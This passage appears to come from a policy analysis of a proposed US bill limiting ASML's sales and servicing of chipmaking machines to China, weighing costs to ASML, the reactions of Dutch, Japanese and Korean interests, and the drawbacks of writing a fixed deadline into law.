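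Restricting servicing would deny China more than a sales ban, although Congress has just weakened that part of the bill. ASML's machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that without the company's help the share of usable chips in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. China can make only about five comparable machines a year, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung "đòn chí mạng"*. A pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in Hindustan Times warns that if servicing were restricted, a Chinese competitor could hire ASML's local engineers, take over the machines and learn from them.

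#### What would it cost?

China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are used in cars and household electronics, and it needs immersion machines to expand that production, so the harmless share of sales of these machines is probably large. By the earlier formula, (1 − s) / s, a ban would block $9 of harmless sales for each dollar of harmful sales denied if a tenth of the machines' output were advanced chips, and $1 if half were. But a factory can switch a machine to advanced chips after buying it, so the share at the time of sale is an unreliable guide. AEI would base the limit on what a machine can do, which would leave the least capable models unrestricted.

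IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts ASML's sales at risk at up to $9 billion, most of what the company sold in China in 2025. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has estimated that a full ban on servicing would cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. That is roughly three quarters of the 20 per cent or so of 2026 revenue that ASML expects from China, and the estimate presumably includes lost machine sales as well as lost servicing. Some of the loss would be temporary if other chipmakers bought the machines.

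#### Dutch, Japanese and Korean interests

The Dutch government wants the US bill to curb ASML's sales stopped. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said so to reporters in Beijing on 25 November, and the next day trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The government objects partly to the bill's reach over a Dutch company, which it calls unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It prefers voluntary cooperation and case-by-case licences. The European Commission has also asked Congress to drop the bill.

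Critics in Europe add that Washington was licensing the sale of Nvidia's H200 to China while asking the Dutch to stop selling older tools. The complaint has some merit, because an ally that gives up sales to keep China short of AI chips gains little if American companies then supply those chips.

Japan's companies have as much to lose. Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does, and the ban on immersion machines would also cover Nikon's models. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam and KLA would gain from stricter Japanese servicing rules, because Tokyo Electron would lose an advantage over them. They have a commercial interest in alignment as well as a security argument for it.

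The bill could both help and hurt South Korea, an American ally. VietTimes notes that Samsung and SK Hynix could benefit if CXMT and YMTC cannot expand, since all four make memory chips. But a ban that applies to every buyer in China would on its face also cover the Korean companies' own plants there, which already depend on yearly American licences. The bill could hurt those plants unless the final text exempts them.

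#### A deadline in law

The bill's sponsors think allies have had long enough, and a fixed date would show them that American patience is limited. It would also let Chinese buyers know how long they have to stock up. CXMT and YMTC have already bought enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+.

Amuse on X argues that a deadline weakens the president's position because he could no longer accept a partial concession or trade it for something else. The newsletter cites an earlier case in which Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, showed the Dutch government an intelligence assessment and a licence to send an extreme ultraviolet machine to China lapsed. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with President Trump at a summit in mid-December, which will test whether there is still room to bargain.

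Putting the controls in a statute also makes them hard to correct. ChinaTalk points out that no future administration could loosen them on its own. Congress made the same choice for satellites in 1998, and correcting it took more than 15 years. If Chinese toolmakers learn to build good immersion machines in five years, the ban will deny China little and still cost ASML its sales there until Congress changes the law.
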